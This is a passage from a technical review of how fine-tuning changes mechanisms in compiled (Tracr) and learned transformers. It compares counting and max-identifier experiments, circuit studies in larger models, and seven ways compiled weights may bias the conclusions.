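| 0.2 | 92.0 / 97.1 | 18.6 / 46.0 | 27.4 / 28.0 | 84.8 / 91.3 |
| 0.5 | 97.0 / 97.6 | 87.9 / 92.6 | 24.0 / 20.8 | 89.3 / 91.8 |
| 0.6 | 98.5 / 96.7 | 83.2 / 82.5 | 26.7 / 20.1 | 89.6 / 90.8 |
| 0.8 | 99.4 / 98.6 | 88.8 / 72.9 | 34.3 / 19.9 | 89.7 / 89.9 |
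| 0.9 | 98.2 / 92.5 | 45.7 / 11.1 | 32.2 / 15.8 | 93.2 / 97.1 |
| 1 | 99.6 / 37.8 | 78.5 / 14.4 | 33.2 / 14.0 | 90.2 / 88.6 |

Without the correlation in the fine-tuning data, the model did well on uncorrelated strings at the lowest and highest learning rates and badly in between. The attention maps suggest the two successes have different causes.

At the lowest learning rate, $10^{-4}$, the attention head in Block 0 still ranked the letters as the program prescribes, and the head in Block 2 attended to the new target letter. Maps of the MLP output in Block 1 also showed the ranking intact. Jain and colleagues found the same attention pattern on three input strings, and again in separate runs with the seventh-largest letter as the target. The model reuses the ranking and replaces the test that decides which rank to read out.

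The planted correlation made little difference at this rate. Even when every fine-tuning string contained it, accuracy on uncorrelated strings was 88.6%, compared with 0.2% for the counter under the same conditions. This is probably because the shortcut is the harder change to make in this program. Shifting the old answer along the alphabet would require a separate rule for each letter, while marking a different rank requires changing two rows of a lookup table.

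The maps don't show whether the MLP layer in Block 1 now marks a different letter or the head in Block 2 reads the marks differently. Nobody has altered the ranking in the fine-tuned model to check that the answer changes with it. The model could therefore be using a new path, though it seems unlikely that fine-tuning would create one and leave both old stages working.

It is also puzzling that the max-identifier learned at $10^{-4}$ when the counter couldn't. Both programs mark certain letters and then select the marked ones, so saturated attention should obstruct both. One difference is that the max-identifier then copies the selected letter straight to the output, while the counter passes its result through an MLP layer that changes its output only in steps and often blocks the gradient. If this is the explanation, the attention in these models was probably less saturated than Tracr's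 default settings would make it, because full saturation would have stopped the max-identifier too.

At the highest learning rate, $10^{-1}$, training distorted the ranking in Block 0, and the head in Block 2 no longer attended to the target letter. Yet accuracy on uncorrelated strings was 99.3%, the highest in the table. Jain and colleagues write that distortion of the ranking leads to poor performance on the new task, which is true at $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-3}$ but not at $10^{-1}$. The model must have found the right letter in some other way, so the evidence favours replacement.

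The attention maps don't show what the new method is. It could be the counting method that Weiss and colleagues saw in one-layer transformers that learned to sort. The distorted attention could also still carry part of the ranking in a form that's hard to recognize.

Whatever its method was, the same model scored only 34.5% on strings with the correlation, while the model trained at $10^{-4}$ scored 82.6%. How the data were made may explain this. In random 46-letter strings over nine letters, "b"s outnumber "a"s by exactly one about 12% of the time, so a counter that always adds 1 should be right that often. But the counters that learned the shortcut scored at most 2.3% on uncorrelated strings, so the uncorrelated sets seem to leave out strings that satisfy the correlation by chance.

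If the fine-tuning data also leave out correlated strings ($C_{Tr} = 0$), the answer that a wrapper would give is never correct in those data. A model that builds a new method can learn to avoid that answer. Avoiding it helps less if the model reuses the ranking, which gives the right letter whether or not the string is correlated. Consistent with this, making only 20% of the fine-tuning strings correlated raised the $10^{-1}$ model's accuracy on correlated strings from 34.5% to 92.0%.

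At intermediate learning rates ($10^{-3}$ and several of the runs at $10^{-2}$), training damaged the ranking without building a good substitute. The updates were probably large enough to disturb the old program but too small to complete a new one in 10,000 steps. The results at $10^{-2}$ are erratic. Accuracy on uncorrelated strings rose from 46.0% at $C_{Tr} = 0.2$ to 92.6% at 0.5, then fell to 11.1% at 0.9. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of this variation is chance. The good result at $C_{Tr} = 0.5$ could come from a repaired ranking or a new method, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

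### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

Lindner and colleagues suggested in the original Tracr paper that compiled models could serve as a testbed for studying how learning affects circuits. As of December 2026, however, no later study appears to have fine-tuned a fully compiled model on a new task and then looked for the old program. Researchers still cite the wrapper result. For example, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) lists it as one of three reported effects of fine-tuning, along with strengthening an existing circuit and bypassing an ability without deleting it.

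Later work on compilers has mostly not fine-tuned compiled models. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) introduced a language that, unlike RASP, can express loops. For tasks where a correct program exists but ordinary training fails to find it, they tried training models on the program's intermediate steps as well as its answers. They used the program as a teacher and did not start training from its compiled weights. *Tracr-Injection* also uses a compiled model as a teacher.

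In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) calculates the weights of arithmetic circuits without training and inserts them into pretrained language models. On six-digit arithmetic, the modified versions of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B reached 99.17% and 100% accuracy. The same models reached only 42.2% and 61.7% when they were instead fine-tuned on 12,800 examples with a method that trains a small set of added weights. Circuits like Sah's would make good subjects for Jain and colleagues' experiment, because they are known exactly but sit inside a realistic model.

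The closest work to that experiment is three papers on Cajal, a programming language for specifying part of a neural network and leaving the rest to training. *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) and *Compiling to recurrent neurons* (2025) found that networks with a compiled part learned faster and from less data than those without one. *Compiling to transformers* (2026) extends the approach to attention. It starts with an attention head compiled from a program that reverses its input under a certain condition, then trains the transformer around that head by gradient descent. The transformer learned to use the compiled program, which shows that training can build on a known mechanism when the rest of the network is free to adapt. A natural next step would be to fine-tune such a model on a second task.

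## Do models that learned their skills from data behave the same way?

Jain and colleagues repeated the counting experiment with a small transformer that had learned to count from examples. This model is the closest available match to the compiled counter. Larger language models are a looser comparison because nobody knows their original mechanisms exactly, but researchers have run causal tests on them that nobody has run on fine-tuned compiled models.

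### The same counting task in a learned model

The learned counter has about 3 million parameters, in six blocks with six attention heads each. Jain and colleagues trained it on strings of 250 letters from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds strings by repeatedly replacing symbols with randomly chosen others. Each string came with tokens that specified a task and a letter, for example to count the "a"s in the last 40 positions. The model learned five types of task.

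Unlike the compiled counter, this model could count either letter on request, which makes its accuracy on the old task more informative.

Jain and colleagues varied how often models had to count "b"s in pretraining. This was the task in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting examples, and in most of the others the task was to count "a"s. After 200,000 steps, the 0.1% model counted "b"s with 27.1% accuracy and the other two with 99.9%. The researchers then fine-tuned each model for 10,000 steps to count only "b"s. In correlated strings, the "b"s outnumbered the "a"s by one.

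The 0.1% model is the best match for the compiled counter, which couldn't count "b"s at all. The table shows the 0.1% model's percent accuracy at counting "b"s after fine-tuning, with correlated test strings first and uncorrelated ones second. Each column is a peak learning rate. The peak rate in pretraining was $10^{-3}$.

| $C_{Tr}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5 / 100 | 79.7 / 99.8 | 29.2 / 51.8 |
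| 0.5 | 100 / 99.9 | 99.7 / 98.1 | 87.5 / 23.7 |
| 0.8 | 100 / 99.8 | 99.7 / 85.7 | 99.7 / 8.9 |
| 1 | 100 / 1.6 | 100 / 0 | 99.9 / 0 |

As with the compiled counter, the learned model picked up the shortcut at every learning rate when every fine-tuning string contained the correlation. When half of the strings contained it, the model learned to count "b"s at $10^{-5}$ but relied on the shortcut at $10^{-6}$. The compiled counter made the same switch between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-3}$. The first row suggests the same explanation, since at $10^{-6}$ the learned model couldn't learn true counting in 10,000 steps even without the correlation.

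The 30% model behaved differently. Its accuracy on uncorrelated strings stayed above 99% at all three learning rates, as long as some fine-tuning strings lacked the correlation. Jain and colleagues write that this model's accuracy was not high initially and that it therefore learned to count "b"s during fine-tuning. But their table lists its accuracy before fine-tuning as 99.9%, so the result mostly shows that an existing skill survived.

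When the fine-tuning data was perfectly correlated ($C_{Tr} = 1$) and the learning rate was $10^{-5}$, the 30% model's accuracy on uncorrelated strings fell from 99.9% to 19.6%, even though counting "b"s correctly would have given the right answer on every fine-tuning string. Perhaps the model began to combine its two counts, which would make it more confident when they agree and wrong when they don't. Evidently, a model can stop relying on a suitable skill it already has. Fine-tuning the compiled counter could not have shown this, because it has only one skill.

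The amount of pretraining matters, as does the share of "b"s. After only 50,000 steps, the 10% model counted "b"s with 15.8% accuracy, and during fine-tuning it behaved much like the 0.1% model. How well a model can already do the new task seems to predict the outcome.

### Recovering the old count

In 0.1% models that had learned the shortcut at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a"s, and accuracy on "b"s fell correspondingly. A neuron in this model is a row of a weight matrix and has at least 192 weights, so fifteen neurons contain at least 2,880 weights, or about 0.1% of the total. In the compiled counter, removing a single weight was enough. Both changes were small, but the first is counted in neurons and the second in weights.

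Jain and colleagues also trained linear probes on the learned models. In most cases a probe could recover the number of "a"s about as well after fine-tuning as before, so the old count usually persists. The probe did noticeably worse only in the 0.1% model at the higher of the two learning rates they compared. Nobody has changed the count of "a"s in a learned model to see whether the answer about "b"s changes too, so the evidence for reuse comes from pruning and the pattern of errors, as it does for compiled models.

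Reverse fine-tuning, which trains the model to count "a"s again, took 100 to 1,000 steps if "b" had been common in pretraining and about 3,000 in the 0.1% model. The baseline, a model that had first learned to count "b"s, took 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The 0.1% model is again the one to compare with the compiled counter, and it needed only about a third fewer steps than the baseline.

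Jain and colleagues also tried a harsher form of fine-tuning, in which they trained models to give the number of "b"s whenever the prompt asked for "a"s. These models recovered about as quickly as the others.

In another experiment, they used three tokens for the counting task in pretraining, two of which were used only for counting "a"s. They then fine-tuned the model to count "b"s using the third token. Afterwards the model failed to count "a"s when prompted with the third token, but it still counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided "b" had been common enough in pretraining. Fine-tuning had changed which prompts made the model count "a"s, but had not removed its ability to do so.

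The compiled and learned experiments can't be compared on every point. Compiled models aren't pretrained, so researchers can't vary how often a skill appeared in pretraining or compare the fine-tuning learning rate with a pretraining rate. The second task for learned models, finding the position of a letter's sixth occurrence, doesn't correspond to the max-identifier. The clearest compiled example of a model keeping one stage of its program and changing the next therefore has no learned version.

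### Teaching a story model to stop writing twists

For a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues trained a 91-million-parameter language model on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompts listed features that a story should have, such as dialogue or a plot twist. They then fine-tuned the model in three ways to stop it writing twists:

- They removed all stories with twists from the data.
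- They also changed requests for foreshadowing into requests for a twist.
- They removed the twist stories and added requests for a twist to stories that had none, so that the model learned to ignore the request.

They used two learning rates for each, which gave six fine-tuned models, and then trained all six on twist stories again. As a control, they trained a model that had no previous training on twist stories. They used a classifier to count how many of the generated stories contained twists.

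Two of the six models had dropped to writing twists in 12% of their stories, the same as the control and probably close to the classifier's error rate. After 30 steps of retraining, these two reached 44% and 56%, compared with 31% for the control. After 3,000 steps, the control had reached 81%, and the six models ranged from 75% to 94%.

Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was measured on about 16 stories. If so, differences of 10 or 20 points could easily be due to chance. The error on held-out twist stories is firmer evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models, and the control's error never got as low.

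This experiment tests only whether the old ability persists. It can't test reuse, because the models had no new task whose answer could depend on that ability.

### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

Prakash and colleagues provide the best evidence of reuse in a full-sized language model. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that survived in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Their prompts describe seven boxes, each containing an object, and the model has to name the object in one of them. The original model was right 66% of the time. A version fine-tuned on conversations reached 67%, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%. In the arithmetic versions, the 72 heads alone scored 72% and 73%, better than the whole original model.

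Prakash and colleagues also found that some heads find the position of the right object in the text and pass it on, while others use that position to fetch the object. They checked this with an interchange intervention, in which they ran a model on one prompt and inserted activations from another prompt that asked about a box in a different place. Both before and after fine-tuning, the model tended to name whatever object stood at the inserted position. The fine-tuned models' answers therefore depend on the same intermediate value as the original's.

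They then copied activations from the arithmetic versions into the original model. Copying only the activations of the heads that fetch the object raised the original to 82%. Fine-tuning had therefore improved a step in the existing method.

A compiled program can't show this kind of improvement because it starts out perfect. The training pressure also differed, since the fine-tuning data consisted of conversations or arithmetic, not questions about boxes, and gave the models no particular reason to develop another way of tracking objects. The authors acknowledge that they studied only one task in one family of models.

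### Kept heads, new heads and new connections

A later study by Gupta and colleagues adds causal evidence for reuse. It looks at models that give up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, and this made the model follow hints in chat format.

They then took eight heads already identified in another version of the model and reset their outputs to what they would have been without the hint. This restored 54% to 73% of the lost answers, whereas resetting random heads restored at most 3%. The small amount of fine-tuning had evidently activated an existing mechanism. They limit their claim to this circuit and note that training may have changed other parts of the model.

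The type of training may matter too. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions using either supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards correct ones. In their main training runs, the circuit kept 59.0% of its original heads after supervised fine-tuning and 72.5% after reinforcement learning.

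These figures should be compared with chance, because the original circuit contained 297 heads, over half of the model's heads, and even unrelated circuits of that size would overlap a great deal. In the final comparison, the circuit left by supervised fine-tuning had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones, while a random choice of 265 heads would include about 46%. The circuit left by reinforcement learning included 68% of the original heads, compared with 51% for a random choice of the same size, which is a clearer sign of reuse.

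Rojas Nunez and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so either the extra training brought original heads back into the circuit, or the search for circuits is noisy enough to drop heads and find them again.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, studied models trained to imitate the long written reasoning of a stronger model. They found that about two thirds of the attention heads in the original circuits stayed active, along with all the MLP layers, and that many new heads joined the circuits.

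It is less clear that the new heads are responsible for the new abilities. Disabling some of them in a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Disabling some in a 7-billion-parameter model raised its score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

The case for rewiring is strongest on tasks that the original model does badly. On the five types of mathematical problem that Wang and colleagues used, full fine-tuning raised their model's accuracy from 16–40% to 79–100%. The early layers of the circuits changed little, and the connections that were added or removed were mostly in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues call the result a new circuit, but we can't tell from a list of changed connections whether it is new or an edit in place, in which old parts do their old jobs on different inputs.

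In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied a more drastic change. They compared ordinary language models, which write from left to right, with versions that had been further trained to fill in missing words anywhere in a text. For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 most influential connections. On a task that requires picking the right name from earlier in a sentence, one pair of models shared about 320 of these connections. On a number puzzle that requires planning ahead, the same pair shared only about 16, and the important components moved to much earlier layers. Conversion changes both the training objective and the direction of attention, so this is probably close to the upper limit of what further training does to a circuit.

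### Whole components or single neurons

Some of these disagreements come from the level at which researchers compare models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how consistently a single model uses the same parts on different inputs for one task. With one standard method, median consistency was 88.6% for whole components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, and 3.9% for individual neurons. If a single unchanged model shows this gap, comparing heads will tend to favour reuse and comparing neurons will tend to favour replacement, whatever fine-tuning did.

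*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found a similar gap in what models represent. The models' activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity above 0.96, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The study also broke these activations down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few learned directions. The similarity of the features fell as low as 0.557. Part of this drop could be because the autoencoder was trained on the original model and fits the fine-tuned one less well.

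A compiled model makes the choice of level easier because its program specifies which variables matter. It is a more limited guide to what kind of change to expect. The compiled counter starts with no ability to count "b"s, so it belongs with the models that Wang and colleagues studied, and when it learned true counting, its attention changed as their results might lead one to expect. It learned wrappers when the data contained a planted shortcut, a constant that turns an old answer into a new one. Ordinary arithmetic problems have no such constant. A learned model also developed wrappers when its fine-tuning data had the same shortcut, but there is little reason to expect them without it.

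## How do compiled weights differ from learned ones, and which way does each difference bias the verdict?

The learned counter behaved like the compiled one in several respects, but other results may depend on how Tracr sets the weights. Compiled weights differ from learned ones in at least seven ways that could affect fine-tuning. Some make the old program look more durable than it would be in a learned model, and others make it look more fragile.

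### Measured differences

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) compared compiled transformers with transformers that had learned the same tasks from data. They note that most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, and that none of its features are in superposition. They think this threatens the validity of any evaluation run on compiled models.

They used the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit, to compare the weights of models that compute the fraction of "x"s. The divergence was 6.87 between the compiled model and the learned one, but only 0.16 between the learned one and a third model, which they had trained to carry the compiled model's circuit. A known circuit therefore doesn't require unusual weights. These figures cover a single program and depend on the histograms' bin width, so the contrast matters more than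 the exact values.

They also tested whether the models respond alike to ACDC, an automatic circuit search that discards connections whose removal has little effect. They replaced the outputs of the rejected components with averages and recorded each model's accuracy at different levels of search strictness. Over five tasks, the average correlation with learned models was 0.57 for compiled models and 0.80 for the trained models with known circuits. Compiled models are therefore a poorer guide than those trained models to the effects of removing parts of a learned model, as pruning does.

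Lindner and colleagues list similar limitations of Tracr. It reserves dimensions for a variable in every layer, even if only one layer uses that variable, while real models probably use the same dimensions for several features. It also builds layers from hand-written matrices and aligns features with individual dimensions. A better compiler could fix these problems, but Lindner and colleagues expect that compiled models will always be simpler than real ones and fit more easily into researchers' existing ideas about transformers. They warn that results from compiled models may not generalize to real ones.

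Neither paper examines how these differences affect fine-tuning on a new task. Jain and colleagues did not fine-tune the same program with and without each property, so the directions of bias in the table rest mostly on reasoning about how training works.

| Property of compiled weights | Pushes the result toward | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Variables don't overlap | persistence | exact for one update, inferred for whole runs |
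| Attention is saturated | wrappers | derived from the softmax gradient, inferred for the results |
| Weights are exact and brittle | apparent replacement | partly measured |
| Many weights and some layers are idle | a new path beside the old one | inferred, with mixed evidence from sparse models |
| The model has only one program | a wrapper or a new mechanism, never a switch to another skill | shown in learned models |
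| Very large and small weights share a learning rate | persistence at low rates, replacement at high ones | derived from Tracr's default settings |
| Each value has its own dimension | small, localized changes | shown for circuit searches, inferred for pruning |

### Variables that don't overlap

When features overlap, as they do in superposition, a training step that changes one also disturbs the others, by an amount that depends on how much they overlap.

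Consider a neuron that reads the residual stream with weights $w$. Its response to a feature is $w \cdot v$, where $v$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose a fine-tuning example contains only a different feature, with direction $u$, and let $\delta$ be the rate at which the error changes with the neuron's input. The gradient is then $\delta u$, and a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $\Delta w = -\eta\,\delta\,u$. The response to $u$ changes by $-\eta\,\delta$, and the response to $v$ changes by

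$$\Delta w \cdot v = -\eta\,\delta\,(u \cdot v).$$

The old feature therefore receives a fraction $u \cdot v$ of the change. In a compiled model this fraction is 0. If the two directions overlap by 0.3, a step that raises the response to "b" by 0.10 also raises the response to "a" by 0.03, even though the example contained no "a". Similarly, a layer that writes 1 unit along $u$ also adds 0.3 units to what later layers read along $v$.

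Over thousands of steps, such disturbances can add up and distort an old variable that the new task doesn't use. Compiled variables are built so that this doesn't happen, which biases the verdict towards persistence. It biases the verdict towards reuse only indirectly, by keeping the old variable available.

An overlap of 0.3 would be large for a single pair of features in a wide model. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.07 in the 192-dimensional stream of Jain and colleagues' learned counter. But a position can contain many features at once, and with 20 unrelated ones the combined disturbance would typically be $\sqrt{20/192}$, or about 0.32, of the update.

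The learned counter may not be this crowded. Gupta and colleagues note that their single-task models have too few features to show superposition, and the learned counter does only five types of task. Comparing it with the compiled counter may therefore reveal little of this bias. The bias matters more for conclusions about language models. Important variables may also overlap less than random ones. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled model into fewer dimensions, the variables its program needed mostly kept separate dimensions.

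Perpendicular directions don't protect a variable completely. The derivation assumes the old feature is absent from the example. If it is present, the update changes the neuron's response to it, whatever the angle between the directions. A compiled stream also has a dimension that contains 1 at every position, so changing a weight on that dimension affects every input.

### Attention that training can't redirect

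In a learned model, a token might receive 1% of a head's attention, and training can raise that share step by step. Under Tracr's default settings, saturation makes this practically impossible.

Training can still adjust the value the counting head fetches, the lookup tables that follow it, and the division of attention among tied tokens. All of these changes act on the "a"s that the head has selected. If they are the easiest way to reduce the error, the fine-tuned model will look like the old program with a wrapper. Saturation therefore favours reuse and persistence. The idle head in Block 0 is an exception, because it starts unsaturated and could attend to the "b"s.

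Saturation's effect on the published results is less certain. Without the planted correlation, attention stayed on the "a"s at the two lowest learning rates, as saturation would predict, but at $10^{-2}$ the head learned to attend to the "b"s, so its attention can't have been completely fixed. The learned counter also fell back on the shortcut at its lowest learning rate, even though Tracr did not write its attention weights. Saturation may make wrappers more likely, but they can evidently form without it.

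Recompiling the counter with an inverse temperature of 10, which is still high enough for correct counting, would help measure this bias. If the counter then learned to count "b"s at $10^{-3}$, saturation had probably stopped it before.

### Programs that break easily

Ordinary training constantly makes small changes to a network's weights, so it tends to find solutions that tolerate them. Compilation does not select for this tolerance. Lintilhac and Shaikh's hand-built transformer, for instance, was far more sensitive to small weight changes than learned transformers were.

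The counter shows how this fragility can arise. Its counting layer expects an input of $1/(w+1)$ for a count of $w$. If the boundaries between counts lie halfway between the expected inputs, the input can fall by a fraction of only

$$\frac{1}{2(w+2)}$$

before the layer outputs the next count. For six "a"s the margin is 6.25%. The head normally fetches a value of 1 from the BOS token, so if training lowered that value to 0.93, the model would count six "a"s as seven. At a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, seven steps with a gradient of 1 would be enough, even without momentum.

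A counter damaged in this way gives wrong answers about "a"s even though nearly all of its program is intact. If the researcher looks only at accuracy, the damage looks like replacement. This biases the verdict toward overstating how much fine-tuning removes.

Some published results fit this explanation. At intermediate learning rates, the max-identifier's ranking broke and no good substitute replaced it. Counters fine-tuned at $10^{-2}$ without the correlation stopped outputting the number of "a"s, but their attention to "a"s recovered during reverse fine-tuning at $10^{-4}$, which suggests the damage was easy to repair.

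These results don't separate the effect of brittle weights from the effect of the new task. A useful control would be to keep training the compiled counter on "a"s at each learning rate. If the counter still broke, the new task would not be the cause.

### Spare room for a new path

A compiled model has a lot of unused capacity. In a counter for five-letter inputs, the residual stream would have about 30 dimensions, and the MLP layer that marks the "a"s needs nine hidden neurons. That layer's two matrices therefore contain about 540 weights, of which at most about 27 have to be non-zero. Block 0 also has an idle attention head, and Block 2 has an idle MLP layer.

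Fine-tuning could use the spare room in a compiled model to build a new mechanism without disturbing the old one. In a crowded model, a new mechanism has to share neurons and dimensions with existing mechanisms, so building it is more likely to damage them. Spare room therefore favours replacement with persistence, in which the new answer comes from a new path and the old program keeps running. The noise that Jain and colleagues added to the weights helped make this room usable.

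Sheng and Fu provide some evidence about whether zeros have this effect, although their models are learned, not compiled. They trained eight-layer transformers with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. Some models had unrestricted weights, and in others 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the weights had to be zero. After supervised training, they trained the models with reinforcement learning. Four tasks required a single logical rule, and five required a combination of rules.

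For each combined task, Sheng and Fu identified the components that were in its circuit but not in the circuits for the corresponding single-rule tasks, then replaced those components' activations with averages. They did this in four models, covering both stages of training, with unrestricted weights and with 75% of the weights at zero. Accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 97.5% or higher in every case.

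The simpler skills could therefore do without the extra components in both dense and sparse models. This somewhat weakens the worry that an old mechanism survives only because a compiled model separates it so cleanly from the rest. It is not strong evidence, because Sheng and Fu chose the extra components for being outside the single-rule circuits.

The effect on the combined tasks was less consistent. In the sparse model trained with reinforcement learning, removing the extra components lowered accuracy on all five tasks, in one case from 97.5% to 29.5%. In the corresponding dense model, accuracy fell by more than one percentage point on only two. Among the models with only supervised training, accuracy fell by more than one point on one task in the sparse model and on three in the dense one. The reinforcement learning results would fit the idea that zeros encourage a model to put new skills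 in separate parts, but the supervised results do not. The two stages also used different training data, so their results can't be read as a before-and-after comparison.

Sheng and Fu also measured how many of the ten strongest groups of connections two circuits shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. After reinforcement learning, the overlap between the unrestricted model and the one with 75% zeros was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline. After supervised training it was 0.137, compared with 0.139. At the other sparsity levels, the overlap after reinforcement learning was above chance:

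| Zero weights | Overlap with unrestricted model | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.287 | 0.215 |
| 50% | 0.326 | 0.186 |
| 75% | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| 90% | 0.167 | 0.109 |

Models with different numbers of zero weights can evidently learn the same tasks with quite different connections. So if a compiled model builds a new path in its idle parts, there is little reason to expect the same path in a dense model. These comparisons don't show how much of a circuit survives further training, because Sheng and Fu compared dense and sparse models at the same stage, not a model's circuits before and after reinforcement learning.

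Their sparse models also differ from compiled ones because training had to keep a fixed share of the weights at zero. Fine-tuning can fill in a compiled model's zeros, so the sparse models lacked the spare capacity that could matter most. Another difference is that zero weights don't guarantee that features have perpendicular directions, so the study doesn't test the overlap derivation directly.

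### A single program

The compiled counter can only count "a"s. Fine-tuning can build on that skill, repurpose its steps or create something new, but it can't switch to another skill that the model already has. Language models have many skills, and fine-tuning may make them rely more on a different one.

In Jain and colleagues' experiments, learned counters that could count "b"s before fine-tuning kept doing so accurately unless every fine-tuning string contained the planted correlation. Counters that couldn't were much more likely to learn the shortcut. A compiled counter always resembles the second group, so studying compiled counters leads us to overestimate how often fine-tuning has to produce either a wrapper or a new mechanism. The evidence for this bias is stronger than for most of the others.

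A compiled program also has no backup components. Gupta and colleagues tested their models with known circuits by replacing the activations of one component at a time with those from another input. On 11 of 16 tasks, replacing any component in the circuit changed the answer every time. They then ran the same test on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, leaving out the first MLP layer. Replacing one component in that circuit changed the answer only 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it.

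This could mean that several parts of GPT-2 small do overlapping work. If fine-tuning damaged one of them, the others might hide the damage. If a researcher intervened on one, the new answer might barely change, even though the model still relied on the mechanism as a whole. A compiled model gives much clearer results, but it can't show how often such redundancy would mislead a researcher.

### Large and small weights under one learning rate

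Basic gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, however large the weight. A change of 0.1 alters a weight of 1 by 10% and a weight of 100 by 0.1%. Compiled models can contain weights of both sizes, because Tracr multiplies attention scores by 100 by default.

The imbalance has a further effect inside an attention head. A score depends on the product of a query weight $p$ and a key weight $q$. If $g$ is the gradient of the error with respect to $pq$, the gradient is $gq$ for the query weight and $gp$ for the key weight. One step therefore changes the product by approximately

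$$-\eta\,g\,(p^2 + q^2).$$

If both weights are 1, the factor in brackets is 2. If their product must be 100, the factor is 200 when both are 10 and 10,001 when one is 100 and the other is 1. The same learning rate can therefore move a compiled score 100 to 5,000 times as far as when both weights are 1. This applies only where attention has a usable gradient, for example among the "a"s and BOS, which must receive equal attention for the counter to work. An update that is harmless elsewhere in the model could upset that balance, and such large movements might also contribute to the unstable training that Jain and colleagues saw.

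The direction of this bias depends on the learning rate. At a low rate, the largest weights hardly change relative to their size, which looks like persistence. At a high rate, the attention scores can change abruptly and destroy the program, which looks like replacement.

The learning rate at which a compiled program breaks can't be used to predict when a learned one would break. The compiled counter switched from the shortcut to true counting at a learning rate about a thousand times higher than the learned counter did, but the two used different optimizers, so this doesn't show that compiled programs are a thousand times more stable.

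### One dimension for each value

In a compiled model, a single dimension of the residual stream can encode whether the current letter is an "a". Learned models rarely align their features with individual dimensions. Rotating the 30-dimensional stream of a compiled counter and adjusting all the weights to match would leave its answers exactly the same, but a neuron that had read one dimension would generally read all 30. A wrapper that had depended on one weight would then depend on about 30.

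This helps explain why removing one weight recovered the count of "a"s in some compiled counters, while the learned ones required removing several whole neurons. Part of the difference comes only from the choice of coordinates, so a fairer comparison would count the directions that fine-tuning changed in each model. Alignment therefore biases pruning toward small, localized wrappers.

The effect on probing depends on the method. Reading the original dimensions directly works only because the compiler assigned them. A linear probe can use any weighted sum of the dimensions, so rotating the residual stream wouldn't reduce the accuracy it can reach.

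Pruning is also easier in compiled models because an idle part contributes exactly zero, so setting its weights to zero makes no difference. In a learned model, a part that does nothing specific to the task may still add a constant that later layers depend on. Gupta and colleagues observed something similar in a model they had trained to carry a compiled program for comparing opening and closing brackets. Replacing the output of any one component outside the circuit with its average left the answer unchanged, but setting the output to zero changed the answer 75% of the time for the median component.

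Removing parts of a learned model can therefore cause damage that has little to do with what those parts compute, and this could hide a wrapper that would be obvious in a compiled model. Gupta and colleagues also found that ACDC identified circuits at least as well in compiled models as in their more realistic ones on almost all tasks for components, and on all but five for connections. So compiled circuits are usually easier to find, but nobody has shown how much easier it is to find a wrapper in a fine-tuned compiled model.

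### Conclusions that survive the biases

Despite these biases, a compiled model can refute a claim about all transformers, because one counterexample is enough. Lindner and colleagues note that training could in principle produce weights like Tracr's, though it is unlikely to. For instance, the counter that scored 98.3% on correlated strings while still attending to the "a"s is strong evidence against the claim that a high score on a new task always shows that a model has learned a new mechanism. Anyone who restricted that claim to language models would have to explain which of their properties makes the difference.

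Compiled models are also useful for calibrating tests. Lindner and colleagues call success on them "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Gupta and colleagues make a similar argument for their benchmark, that a method that can't find a known circuit in a small model is unlikely to find the right one in a large language model. Earlier comparisons had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and a method that learns which components to keep, but ACDC did significantly better on the benchmark's 16 main models. A researcher could test pruning the same way, by adding a known wrapper to a compiled counter and checking whether pruning finds it.

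This argument assumes that compiled models are always easier than language models, which isn't true. Pruning weights by their gradients can miss a saturated attention head in a compiled model, even if the method would work on a learned model. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the very small gradients in their models caused some gradient-based methods to do badly. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that some methods might rely on features that only real models have. A failure on a compiled model is therefore a reason to look for the cause before rejecting the method.

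Despite all seven biases, a conclusion about fine-tuning still holds if it needs only one example to prove it or if it is also true of the learned counter. Fine-tuned models can score almost perfectly on a new task by adapting an old skill, as both counters did. Both counters learned the shortcut at every learning rate when it always worked, and when it worked half the time, the learning rate determined whether they relied on it. Fine-tuning can destroy most of a program's recognizable structure, as it did in the compiled counter at the highest learning rate. That result refutes the claim that fine-tuning never removes an old mechanism, but brittle weights may have made the removal unusually easy.

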